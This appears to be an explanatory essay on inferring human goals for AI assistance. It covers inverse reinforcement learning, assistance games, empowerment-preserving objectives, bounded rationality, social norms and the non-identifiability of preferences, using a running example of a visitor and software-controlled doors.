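# Modelling bounded rationality and social norms when estimating what humans can do or want

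## Helping people whose goals are unknown

An AI system usually has to help people before their goals are clear, because instructions leave things out and people change their minds partway through a task. Researchers have tried two approaches. The system can infer a person's goal from their behaviour and help them achieve it, or it can try to keep many different goals within the person's reach without inferring which one they have. Both approaches require an assumption about how people choose, including the mistakes they make and what they believe others expect of them.

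Suppose Ana enters a public building one evening. A reading room, a workshop and a staff kitchen open off the entrance hall. All three are locked, and software controls the locks. Security rules let the software open at most two of the doors. Ana has not said where she is going.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment: where Ana stands, which doors are open, what time it is. An *action* is anything she or the software can do in a state, such as turning left or releasing a lock. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, Ana's policy might give a 70% probability to turning left when she enters. A *goal* is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. If Ana wants to be in the reading room, her goal is the set of all states in which she is there, whatever the time and whichever other doors are open. Her *possible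 goals* are all the goals the software takes into account for her, including those she does not have tonight and may never have.

For each possible goal, the *human model* gives the policy that the software assumes Ana would follow if she had that goal. Its predictions are conditional on the goal, so it can predict that someone looking for the workshop will turn right first without implying anything about whether Ana is looking for it.

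### Working out the goal

The older approach starts from reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies a reward function (a score for what happens in each state) and a machine learns behaviour that earns a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the task is to find the reward function that an actor is optimising, given measurements of the actor's behaviour over time. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes this formulation from the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. A goal in the sense above is a simple reward function that gives one point for every state inside the set and none for any state outside it. When Ana walks past the workshop and stops at the reading-room door, the goal of reaching the reading room explains her path better than the goal of reaching the workshop.

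Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's reward function and then having a robot act on it. The first is that the robot would adopt the person's reward as its own. After watching someone head for the coffee every morning, it would try to get coffee for itself, when it should learn that the person wants coffee. This is easy to repair by giving the robot the fixed objective of getting the human what the human wants. The second flaw is deeper. Inverse reinforcement learning treats the observed behaviour as an efficient way of doing the task, but making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher slows down, explains the steps, shows where the spare supplies are and lets the pupil try.

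One way to help people whose goals are unknown is to model the problem as an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same world, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. Because they share the reward, the best joint behaviour can include the human teaching and the robot learning, without a programmer having to specify either.

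One of their examples shows how this can lead a person away from the most efficient choice. A person and a robot make office supplies, and only the person knows how much paperclips are worth relative to staples. The person goes first and makes two items, in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The best first move on its own is two staples, worth 1.02, against 1.00 for one of each. But a robot that sees two staples will conclude that the person strongly prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. So the person does better to give up 0.02 now and gain about 4 later. In the optimal solution, everyone whose paperclip value lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55) makes one of each. A robot that assumed simple efficiency would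 wrongly conclude that nearly all of these people value the two items exactly equally.

For some years assistance games stayed small. The paper *AssistanceZero* (2025) lists earlier work with around ten or fewer possible reward settings, in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons, and moves to an environment with about 10^400. The number of goals is therefore less of an obstacle than it was. But the paper still assumes, for simplicity, that human behaviour depends only on the current state and the reward. This is harmless for an ideal player, but less obviously harmless for a person who remembers what the assistant did last time.

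### Leaving the goal open

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take the second route. Their robot works with a set of possible goals, without any beliefs about which ones people actually have. The set is wide enough that every state of the world falls within at least one goal, and the robot acts to keep people able to attain many of them. Heitzig and Potham draw on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach to welfare, which looks at what people are able to do and be. In Ana's building, software of this kind would open whichever two doors leave her able to do the most, and it could choose them before she took a step.

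Heitzig and Potham argue against guessing a person's goals because goals change, behaviour may not reveal them, and predictions about an individual stay uncertain. A system that guesses wrongly can leave shut the one door Ana needed. A system that keeps options open without guessing avoids this mistake, but it could open the reading room and the workshop because they look like a good range of options, which wouldn't help Ana tonight if she came for the kettle in the kitchen. She could ask for the kitchen, and Heitzig and Potham expect their system to follow instructions, because a person whose instructions work can attain more goals. Their working hypothesis is that a system that ignores people's actual goals can be both useful and safe. Their paper derives a measure and works through stylised situations, but it reports no trials with people.

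They also object that assistance games presuppose a true utility function (a reward function that captures what the person wants) which the robot can identify. That seems a little strong. In the two-stage version studied by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where the robot first learns and then acts alone, the robot does best by acting on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, so it never has to identify the true one. It does need reasonable beliefs about how likely each reward function is, and it gets them only if its model of how the human chooses is roughly right.

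A defender of the first route could also reply that people value having options, so a system that had properly learned what they value would leave their options alone. This is fair, but it depends on the system learning those values properly, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person of unknown rationality wants.

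The two routes can also be combined. Heitzig and Potham sketch a system that starts out ignorant of a person's goals, updates its beliefs as it watches the person, and gives likelier goals more weight in the measure. By setting how fast the system learns and forgets, a designer could place it anywhere between an assistant that serves one inferred goal and one that only widens options. Something between the two looks more practical than either extreme.

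### What a human model does on each route

Software can use a model of human behaviour to infer what people want from what they do, but the inference depends on the model. Suppose the reading room is to the left of the entrance and the workshop is to the right, the software starts with equal odds on the two, and Ana turns left. If people in the model always head straight for the room they want, the software can be certain that Ana wants the reading room. If newcomers like Ana turn the wrong way three times in ten, the probability that she wants the reading room is only 70 per cent. If everyone turns left on arrival because the noticeboard hangs there, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

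A robot can learn more about what people want from their behaviour if it allows for some error than if it assumes they are as competent as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a version of this idea with simulated humans who steered a robot around a grid, after which the robot had to act alone on the reward function it had inferred. One setting controlled how close to optimal the robot expected the demonstrations to be. At the lowest value, the robot treated them as unrelated to the human's preferences and learned nothing. At the highest, it expected perfection, and because many reward functions lead to the same perfect path, the demonstrator could not show it which one was true. The robot came closest to the performance of a robot that knew the true reward function when the setting was between these extremes.

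The second route needs the human model for a different purpose, to distinguish options a person could really use from those that are only nominally available. Suppose the basement of Ana's building has four more rooms behind identical unmarked doors, and she has time to try only one. If all four are unlocked, she still has only a one in four chance of reaching the room she wants, because she cannot tell the doors apart. Her goal has no effect on which room she reaches. A sign on each door would help her more than a fifth unlocked room, but software that only counted unlocked doors would record four new options from the unlocking and no benefit from the signs.

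When the software estimates what Ana wants, errors in its model of her lead it to infer a goal she does not have. When it estimates what she can do, they lead it to misjudge her abilities, and it may take away her access to a room she would have used in exchange for several she would never have found.

### Bounded rationality and social norms

A model that assumes Ana always takes the best action for her goal would be wrong about her most evenings, though it would be easy to write. *Bounded rationality*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means choice limited by time, knowledge, attention and computing ability. For example, a map by the entrance shows a short cut to the workshop through the courtyard, but Ana is late and does not stop to read it. She takes the long way round and arrives after the workshop has closed. She wanted to get there, and walking on was not foolish given what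 she knew and how little time she had.

Some of these departures are random slips, which tend to average out over many observations. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that people also depart from rationality in systematic ways, through biases such as loss aversion and through limited mental capacity, which leads to forgetfulness, short planning horizons and false beliefs. If Ana turns left every evening for a month because she wrongly believes that the workshop is on the left, software that allows only for random slips will assign a higher and higher probability to her wanting the reading room.

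The staff kitchen raises a different difficulty. Ana knows where it is and could open the door, but she won't go in because visitors don't, so unlocking it gives her very little. A *social norm* is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to expect it of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises the best-known account of this kind, by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which a person prefers to conform on condition that she expects others to conform (the empirical expectation) and believes they think one ought to (the normative expectation). If Ana saw other visitors making tea in the kitchen while the staff looked on without minding, she would lose both expectations and probably walk in.

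Whether people follow a social norm depends on what they believe about others, which separates social norms from moral ones. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) tells the two apart by what counts as an excuse. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for unpaid dues, but nobody would accept a similar defence of murder. She also distinguishes social norms from conventions such as driving on the right. Drivers who expect everyone else to drive on the right have reason enough to do the same for their own safety, whereas a social norm often requires people to act against their immediate interest. A system that has to predict behaviour therefore can't rely only on watching what a person does. It also has to represent what that person believes about other people, and those beliefs may be mistaken.

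Norms can also shape behaviour when nobody is seen to follow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 1972 study of the Ik, a hunter-gatherer people, at a time of starvation. The Ik had a norm of reciprocity, and they went to great lengths to avoid situations where it would apply. Some hunted alone so they would not have to share the catch. An observer inferring their goals without knowing about the norm might well conclude that these hunters liked solitude.

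Bounded rationality and norms overlap because following a norm saves people the effort of working out what to do each time. Bicchieri describes learned norms as default rules that people apply without much thought until conforming becomes too burdensome. Norms can also expand what people can do. Because most people tell strangers the truth, Ana can ask a passer-by where the workshop is and get there without the map.

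Heitzig and Potham outline a human model that can include much of this. The modelled person acts partly from habit and partly from deliberate but imperfect choice, and has beliefs about how other people will act. Norms influence both the habits and the beliefs. The outline leaves open how much of this detail a human model must contain. Each added detail, such as how often people slip or a norm about kitchens, can change the measure of what a person can attain, sometimes enough to change which door the software should open. It is also hard to find out what belongs in the model, because telling one of Ana's mistakes from one of her preferences seems to require knowing what she was trying to do.

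## Why behaviour does not settle what a person wants

On most evenings Ana crosses the courtyard on her way to the workshop. She may enjoy the courtyard, or she may put up with it because the workshop is on the other side, and watching her cross it does not show which. To infer her reward function, software needs an assumption about her *planner*, the mapping from her goals or rewards to her actions, including her errors. Watching her in varied circumstances can reveal a great deal about what she wants if that assumption is right. If nobody knows the planner, even a complete record of her behaviour fits almost any account of what she wants.

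### When the planner is known

Suppose Ana always takes the best action for her reward function, and the software knows what she does in every state. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it fits whatever she does. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed this problem in 2000, in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Ng and Russell worked out the whole class of reward functions that fit an optimal policy, then picked the one that most favours the observed policy over the alternatives. This gives the software an answer, but Ana's behaviour is no reason to prefer that answer to the others in the class.

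Reward shaping produces rival reward functions that are harder to dismiss than one that is zero everywhere. It uses a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. At 0.9, a reward of 10 one step away is worth 9 now. Shaping gives every place an arbitrary number, its potential. At each step, it adds the discounted potential of the place where Ana ends up to her reward and subtracts the potential of the place where she started. If the courtyard has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has 0, she gains 9 on entering the courtyard from the hall and loses 10 on leaving it a step later. Discounted back to the moment she left the hall, that loss is 9, which cancels the gain. If she stays in the courtyard forever, she loses 1 at every further step, and those losses, discounted in the same way, also total 9.

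Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that changes of this kind leave the optimal policies the same in every environment. Software therefore cannot distinguish an Ana who feels nothing about the courtyard from one who loves arriving and hates leaving. This is mostly harmless for an assistant, because the same actions are optimal under both reward functions wherever she goes.

Within a single building the ambiguity is wider, and it can do harm. Cao and colleagues study people who are *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that better actions are exponentially more likely. A rationality parameter, beta, runs from 0 (random choice) to infinity (always the best action). Such a person reveals more than a perfect maximiser does, because the frequency of her second-best action shows how close it comes to the best. Even so, many reward functions fit her policy. For any assignment of a value v to each state,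 exactly one reward function produces both that v and the observed policy:

reward(s, a) = (1/beta) × log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and v(s) is roughly the total reward she can expect from s onwards. Her behaviour determines the logarithmic term but not v, which can take any value in each state. In a building with 1,000 states and four actions in each, a reward function consists of 4,000 numbers. Her action probabilities provide only 3,000 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves 1,000 numbers undetermined, one for each state.

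Suppose that beta is 1 and that Ana takes the courtyard on 73% of evenings and otherwise goes straight home, which is worth 0 to her. The courtyard route must then be worth 1, since e/(1 + e) is about 0.73. That value could come entirely from the pleasure of the walk, entirely from the workshop a step later, or from any mixture of the two. If it all came from the workshop, the workshop would have to be worth about 1.11 at a discount factor of 0.9. The difference matters if the workshop moves across town, because Ana will keep coming if she likes the walk but stop if she likes the workshop. Cao and colleagues note that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly treat the person as short-sighted. Such a method would attribute all of the route's value to the walk.

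A second set of observations can settle the mixture. Suppose Ben has the same rewards and the same beta as Ana but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5, and he takes the courtyard on 65% of evenings. For him the route is worth about 0.6. Ana's behaviour gives walk + 0.9 × workshop = 1, and Ben's gives walk + 0.5 × workshop = 0.6. The workshop is therefore worth 1 and the walk 0.1. Cao and colleagues prove the general version: two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward function up to a constant added throughout, which changes nothing the person does. (They assume that rewards depend on the state and the action only. If rewards could also depend on where the action leads, shaped rivals would survive in every environment with the same discount factor.)

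Two papers suggest that observing several people or environments is a fairly practical way to resolve this ambiguity. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an easily checked condition that holds exactly when observations of several people suffice to identify the reward. It also describes cases where the reward stays ambiguous but the data are still good enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an observer who can choose the environments, and shows that the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Going from a thousand states to a million would at most double the paper's bound.

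But all these results assume the planner is known. If Ana's beta were 2, the same 73% would mean that the courtyard route was worth 0.5. And if she were mistaken about where the courtyard leads, the equations would describe the route she actually took rather than the one she thought she was choosing.

### When the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann simplify the task by assuming that the observer knows the environment and the complete policy. The observer can therefore predict every action and would learn nothing from watching further. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. They call a pair *compatible* with the policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly the observed behaviour.

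Every possible reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because it can be combined with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward it receives. This is a "no free lunch" result, meaning a proof that no method of inference can succeed without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann liken it to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

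The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy for the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever an assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function it cannot rule out. Acting on its best guess does not protect it, because all the guesses fit the behaviour equally well.

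Ana's building shows how this happens. In the hall she can turn left to the reading room or right to the workshop. On some evenings a sign points to the workshop. She turns right when the sign is up and left otherwise. That is her complete policy, and each row below reproduces it.

| Account of Ana | Reward for left, right (no sign) | Reward for left, right (sign) | Planner | What would help her |
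|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken about the way | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Takes the better turn if there is a sign; otherwise mixes up left and right | Put the sign up every evening |
| Fully rational | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always takes the better turn | Leave things as they are |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Turns left without the sign and right with it, whatever the rewards | Nothing makes a difference |
| Anti-rational | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always takes the worse turn | Send her the other way every time |
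| Easily diverted | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Takes the better turn if there is no sign; otherwise takes the worse one | Take the sign down for good |

Most people would choose the mistaken Ana, who wants the workshop and needs directions. Armstrong and Mindermann call the rational, indifferent and anti-rational accounts degenerate. Anyone can build them mechanically from any policy, and they give no insight into her. The easily diverted Ana comes from reversing the sign of the mistaken Ana's rewards and reversing her planner to match, but this account also makes sense. Adding 1 to all the easily diverted Ana's rewards makes the reading room worth 1 and the workshop 0, so she wants to read and a prominent notice leads her astray. Helping her means doing the opposite of what would help the mistaken Ana.

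More observation would not distinguish between the rows. If the software hung a map in the hall and Ana turned right, each row would need only one more entry to fit. In the case of Ana and Ben, a second situation helped because it gave a second equation with no new unknowns. Here every new situation also adds an unknown, namely how Ana errs in it.

### Why simplicity does not exclude the wrong accounts

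When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference would not remove the degenerate accounts, because they are among the simplest accounts there are.

The complexity of an object is measured here as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If the shortest program for a person's policy is a million characters long, no compatible pair of planner and reward function can be much shorter, because adding a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward function produces the policy. The fully rational pair can be built from the policy by adding a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and a planner that chooses the highest reward available. These additions take perhaps a few hundred characters. The indifferent and anti-rational pairs are about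 as short, so all three are close to the minimum length.

A realistic account of a person's behaviour is probably more complex than the simplest one, because it must specify how much of each choice is error. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts people's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A realistic model of how people choose has to include the size of that effect for each kind of goods, and perhaps for each person. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that realistic accounts are more complex as a conjecture with qualitative support. It is the weakest part of their argument, because somebody might yet find a compact theory of human error.

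Even a compact theory of error would not settle whether Ana is mistaken or easily diverted. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function takes little more than two minus signs, so the two accounts are about equally complex whatever the true theory is. This seems the most troubling part of the result, because an assistant that got the sign wrong would work against the person with full confidence.

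The obvious repairs do not work well. One could count the time a program takes as well as its length, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs would still have low complexity. One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, but a mixture that treats the person as indifferent in some states and fully rational in others can divide the complexity between the two in any proportion. However, program length depends on the programming language, and the realistic account could be a single character in a language designed for the purpose, though somebody would have to know that account before designing the language.

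If an assistant could look inside a person's head, it would still have to interpret what the internal states represent, and behaviour does not settle that. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and can lose only if her opponent Bob holds both of the remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out that Bob probably does not have the tens. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he does have them. The two motives give exactly opposite rewards for this hand but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but one would still have to trust that a variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that.

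### How people manage it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs *normative assumptions*: beliefs, not derivable from observation alone, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption is that people's choices show their goals better when they have correct directions. This favours the explanation that Ana was mistaken over the explanation that she is easily diverted. The assumption is reasonable, but no record of where she walked could confirm it.

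People constantly infer one another's goals and mostly get them right, which is the obvious objection to the theorem. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can do this even when the other person fails, which allows them to step in and help. Their software infers goals from both successful and unsuccessful sequences of actions by modelling the other party as a planner that searches a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Someone who plans this way might start down a path that turns out to be blocked. The software succeeds because its designers gave it this model of planning, whereas the theorem only concerns observers who have no such model.

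The theorem also applies to human observers, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about minds that they did not learn by observing behaviour. The objection therefore does not refute the theorem, because it relies on the kind of assumptions the theorem shows are necessary. It is still encouraging, because it suggests that workable assumptions exist and that people largely agree on them.

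People do not entirely agree on how to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite research showing that people disagree about which answer to a standard choice problem is rational, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument. An engineer who wants to copy people's shared assumptions into a machine would have to decide whose version to copy. Later researchers have tried to learn from data how people err, but they also have to start from some assumption of this kind.

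Asking Ana what she wants would not settle the question by itself, because speaking is also behaviour and a complete policy already includes her answers. If she says she is looking for the workshop, that answer is consistent with every row of the table. The easily diverted Ana, for example, says "the workshop" because the sign is in front of her. To count her answer as evidence, the software needs a model of speech in which people usually know what they want, understand the question and try to answer it truthfully.

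That model is again a normative assumption, but a rather good one. It is much less demanding than a theory of every human error, and people rely on it whenever they take an order in a café. It is less reliable when the question is unfamiliar or difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change what people report about their own values.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient has filled in a survey about risky treatments, but the answers contradict one another. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed using the answers to estimate how much the patient misweights probabilities and overweights losses relative to gains. The physician would then correct for both distortions and choose a treatment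 based on the resulting preferences. This works only if the patient would, on reflection, want to follow the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and the physician cannot learn that from the survey.

### Predicting a person perfectly

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by imagining an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, and he considers it far from solved.

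Christiano points out that most of machine learning judges a model by how well it predicts. All five accounts of Ana predict her behaviour perfectly, so training on prediction cannot choose between them. Even a perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine act only as well as that person. To do better, the machine must know which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard as mistakes. He concludes that the error model is "the main affair", and he doubts that writing one is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

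This matters more as AI systems improve. Christiano expected ordinary progress to produce good predictors of human behaviour, and he was interested in the difficulty that would be left. Better prediction brings an observer closer to a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, but Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains even with that table.

He allows that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains. People drive from one place to another more or less rationally, so treating their deviations as noise does little damage. He does not expect such models to be good enough for designing a city or running a company. That seems right, perhaps because nearly everyone agrees about what counts as a mistake on a short drive.

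Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the person has a reward function and ask whether anyone could find it. Christiano thinks a mature cognitive science might show that the question is not well defined, a possibility they mostly set aside. If there were a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, he suggests, it would probably be something like reproductive success, and nobody wants an assistant that pursues that on their behalf.

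### Whether there is a preference to find

Economists have argued about this for years because they need to know what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and named the price at which they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with the same things. The median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. Few people would defend the difference, but the data do not show which figure is wrong, or whether both are.

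Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They argue that this approach treats each person as an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell, and that faults in the shell stop the agent from getting what it wants. Economists who use this model explain the faults with psychology but give no psychological account of the agent itself.

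To test the idea of purification, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever dessert the cafeteria displays more prominently, cake or fruit. They then give him perfect attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control, and change nothing else. Purification assumes that this Joe would choose the same dessert however the two were displayed. But he may know every fact about health and pleasure and still find that neither dessert is better for him overall. He would still feel drawn to the more prominent one, and taking it would not be an error in reasoning. If rationality did require him to have a fixed preference, he would have to invent one, and it would be a stretch to say that Joe had held it all along.

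Some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sell households the same gas at different tariffs, and people often fail to pick the cheapest. We can check that choice because the options can be ranked objectively by price. We can't check a choice between a mug and some money in the same way, because those options have no objective ranking.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by separating the reasoning process from the coherence of the preferences it produces. If purified preferences only have to be coherent, nobody needs to assume that there is a perfect reasoner inside Joe. This answers the psychological objection well, but it helps less when someone has to act on the result, because an unwavering preference for cake and one for fruit are both coherent.

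In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) avoid relying on hidden preferences. They define option A as better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available. They accept that this criterion often can't rank two options when a person's choices conflict. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later, and picked unhealthy snacks more often when choosing in the late afternoon than after lunch. If a worker switches between an apple and a chocolate bar in this way, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks neither above the other.

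An analyst can infer a single preference by discarding some of the choices. The remaining choices favour the apple if the analyst discards those the worker made while hungry in the late afternoon, and the chocolate if the analyst discards those made after lunch, when the worker could not imagine being hungry. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar reversal and remark that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". Deciding which choices to discard is itself a normative assumption, though their method usefully shows exactly where the analyst made it.

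Even perfectly consistent choices can fail to reveal what is good for a person. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) gives the example of a man who can split $10 equally with a partner or keep it all. Suppose each dollar adds 1 to his well-being, and guilt subtracts 20 if he keeps everything when he could have shared. Sharing gives him 5 and keeping everything gives him −10, so he always shares. If someone else imposed the unequal split, he would have 10 and no guilt, and would be better off. Now suppose he also dislikes having more than his partner, so that the whole $10 is worth only 3 to him. He makes the same choices as before, but the imposed split would leave him worse off than sharing. Giving him the option to let someone else impose the split would not reveal which preferences he has, because he would feel responsible for that choice too.

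In this case the planner is fully rational. The ambiguity comes from a reward that depends on what else he could have done. Cao and colleagues' theorem does not cover such rewards, because it applies only to rewards that depend solely on states and actions. The case is also ordinary, because people often follow norms of fairness to avoid feeling guilty.

### Goals that change or form along the way

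So far Ana's rewards have stayed fixed, and that assumption matters more than it seems to. Cao and colleagues also consider a Boltzmann-rational person observed many times over a fixed number of steps. If her rewards may change from one step to the next, her policy leaves them as undetermined as before. If they stay the same, and her actions can take her through the building in varied enough ways, her policy determines them up to a constant, given the reward at the end.

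People change their minds. If Ana turns left from Monday to Wednesday and right from Thursday on, she may have learned the way to the workshop or she may have tired of reading. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, a study by the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, participants judged an agent's goal from its movements. Across two experiments, a model in which the goal could change partway matched their judgements best, and a model with a single fixed goal did poorly. People seem ready to explain an odd path by a change of goal. Allowing for such changes gives an observer a more realistic account of people, but it also adds another possible explanation for any behaviour.

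Inferring what people want from their behaviour is even harder when they form a preference while choosing. Infante and colleagues recount how this happened to the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of rational choice. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Many people make the same two choices, which together violate Savage's own axioms. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. In each pair, the options differed only if one of the first 11 tickets was drawn, so he concluded that the other 89 should not matter.

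Savage may have discovered what he had preferred all along, or he may equally have formed a new preference because he wanted to be consistent. He admitted that he still felt drawn to his first answers. An assistant watching him would have to decide which answers to act on. If the assistant had suggested the lottery tickets itself, it would have helped create the preference it then acted on.

A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that where a preference is undefined or very uncertain, a system could default to maximising the person's agency, even if this predictably satisfies their preferences less well. Heitzig and Potham take a similar approach, which also requires a human model.

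## Counting the goals a person can attain

Software that keeps Ana's options open needs a way to compare arrangements of doors. For each possible goal, Heitzig and Potham estimate how well Ana would attain it if it were her goal. They then combine the estimates into a single figure, her *power*, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of goals she can attain.

The only requirement on the list of possible goals is *coverage*, meaning that every state lies in at least one goal. A list with only the reading room and the workshop fails, because Ana is in neither when she stands in the hall. Coverage keeps a designer from ignoring part of the world altogether, but it is a weak condition, since a single goal containing every state would satisfy it.

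### One goal at a time

The *goal-attainment capability*, C, is a number between 0 and 1 for each state and each possible goal. Three rules determine it:

- If the state lies in the goal, C = 1.
- If the state lies outside the goal and nothing further can happen, C = 0.
- Otherwise, C = γ × (expected C of the next state).

Here γ is a discount factor, as before. The software predicts the possible next states from its own policy, the policy that the human model gives Ana for this goal, and other people's policies averaged over their possible goals.

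Suppose γ is 0.9 and the workshop is two steps from the hall, through a corridor. In the human model, when Ana wants to reach the workshop, she finds the corridor 70% of the time and otherwise goes home. In the corridor, C is 0.9. In the hall, it is 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0) = 0.567, which is her 70% chance of arriving, discounted for two steps. C is therefore the discounted probability that she attains the goal.

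The calculation stops as soon as Ana reaches the reading room, so a minute there counts as much as a whole evening. To distinguish the two, a designer would need states that record how long she has stayed, so that "Ana has read for an hour" could be a goal.

Heitzig and Potham derive part of this from axioms. C may depend only on how likely the various courses of events are. It is 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal and 1 when she has already reached it. In every other state C is below 1, even if she is sure to reach the goal, because a goal can stop mattering on the way. C depends only on her capabilities in the states that might come next, and it rises when they rise. Finally, if two states can lead to the same next state with the same probability, which of the two is better must not depend on how good that next state is.

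This last condition underlies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard argument for ranking gambles by expected utility. Applied here, the theorem shows that C must come from transforming the capabilities of the next states, averaging the results, and transforming the average back.

The axioms do not determine which transformation to use. Suppose Ana's next step leads to her goal or to a dead end with equal probability. Leaving discounting aside, plain averaging gives a capability of 0.5. Taking square roots first and squaring the average gives 0.25, while squaring first and taking the root of the average gives about 0.71. All three satisfy the axioms. Heitzig and Potham pick plain averaging because it is the simplest. Stricter axioms could have ruled out the alternatives, but they find such axioms hard to defend outside theories of rational choice and think it "more honest to make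 a pragmatic choice".

### Adding up the goals

A person's power in a state s, written I(s), combines her capabilities for all possible goals g:

I(s) = log₂ of the sum, over all g, of C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta), called the *reliability parameter*, must be above 1. The sum is the effective number of goals Ana can attain. If she can attain two goals for sure and no others, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit. If she can attain four for sure and no others, her power is 2 bits. Each doubling of the sum adds one bit.

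The formula for power contains a sum because the measure must satisfy four axioms. First, it must treat all goals alike. Second, it must increase continuously with each capability. Third, if Ana could attain a goal equally well in two states, that goal must not affect which state gives her more power. Fourth, adding a goal she cannot attain must not change her power. Any measure that meets these conditions must transform every capability in the same way, add up the results and put the total on some scale.

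The exponent comes from two more axioms. Under *delay invariance*, multiplying every capability by the same factor, as a delay would, never changes which of two states ranks higher. Since some capabilities can be zero, only powers of C have this property. Under *reliability preference*, shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. If Ana has a 50% chance of reaching each of two rooms, changing the chances to 60% and 40% increases her power. With ζ = 2, the sum rises from 0.50 to 0.52. This axiom requires an exponent above 1 and reverses the Pigou–Dalton principle of welfare economics, by which moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement.

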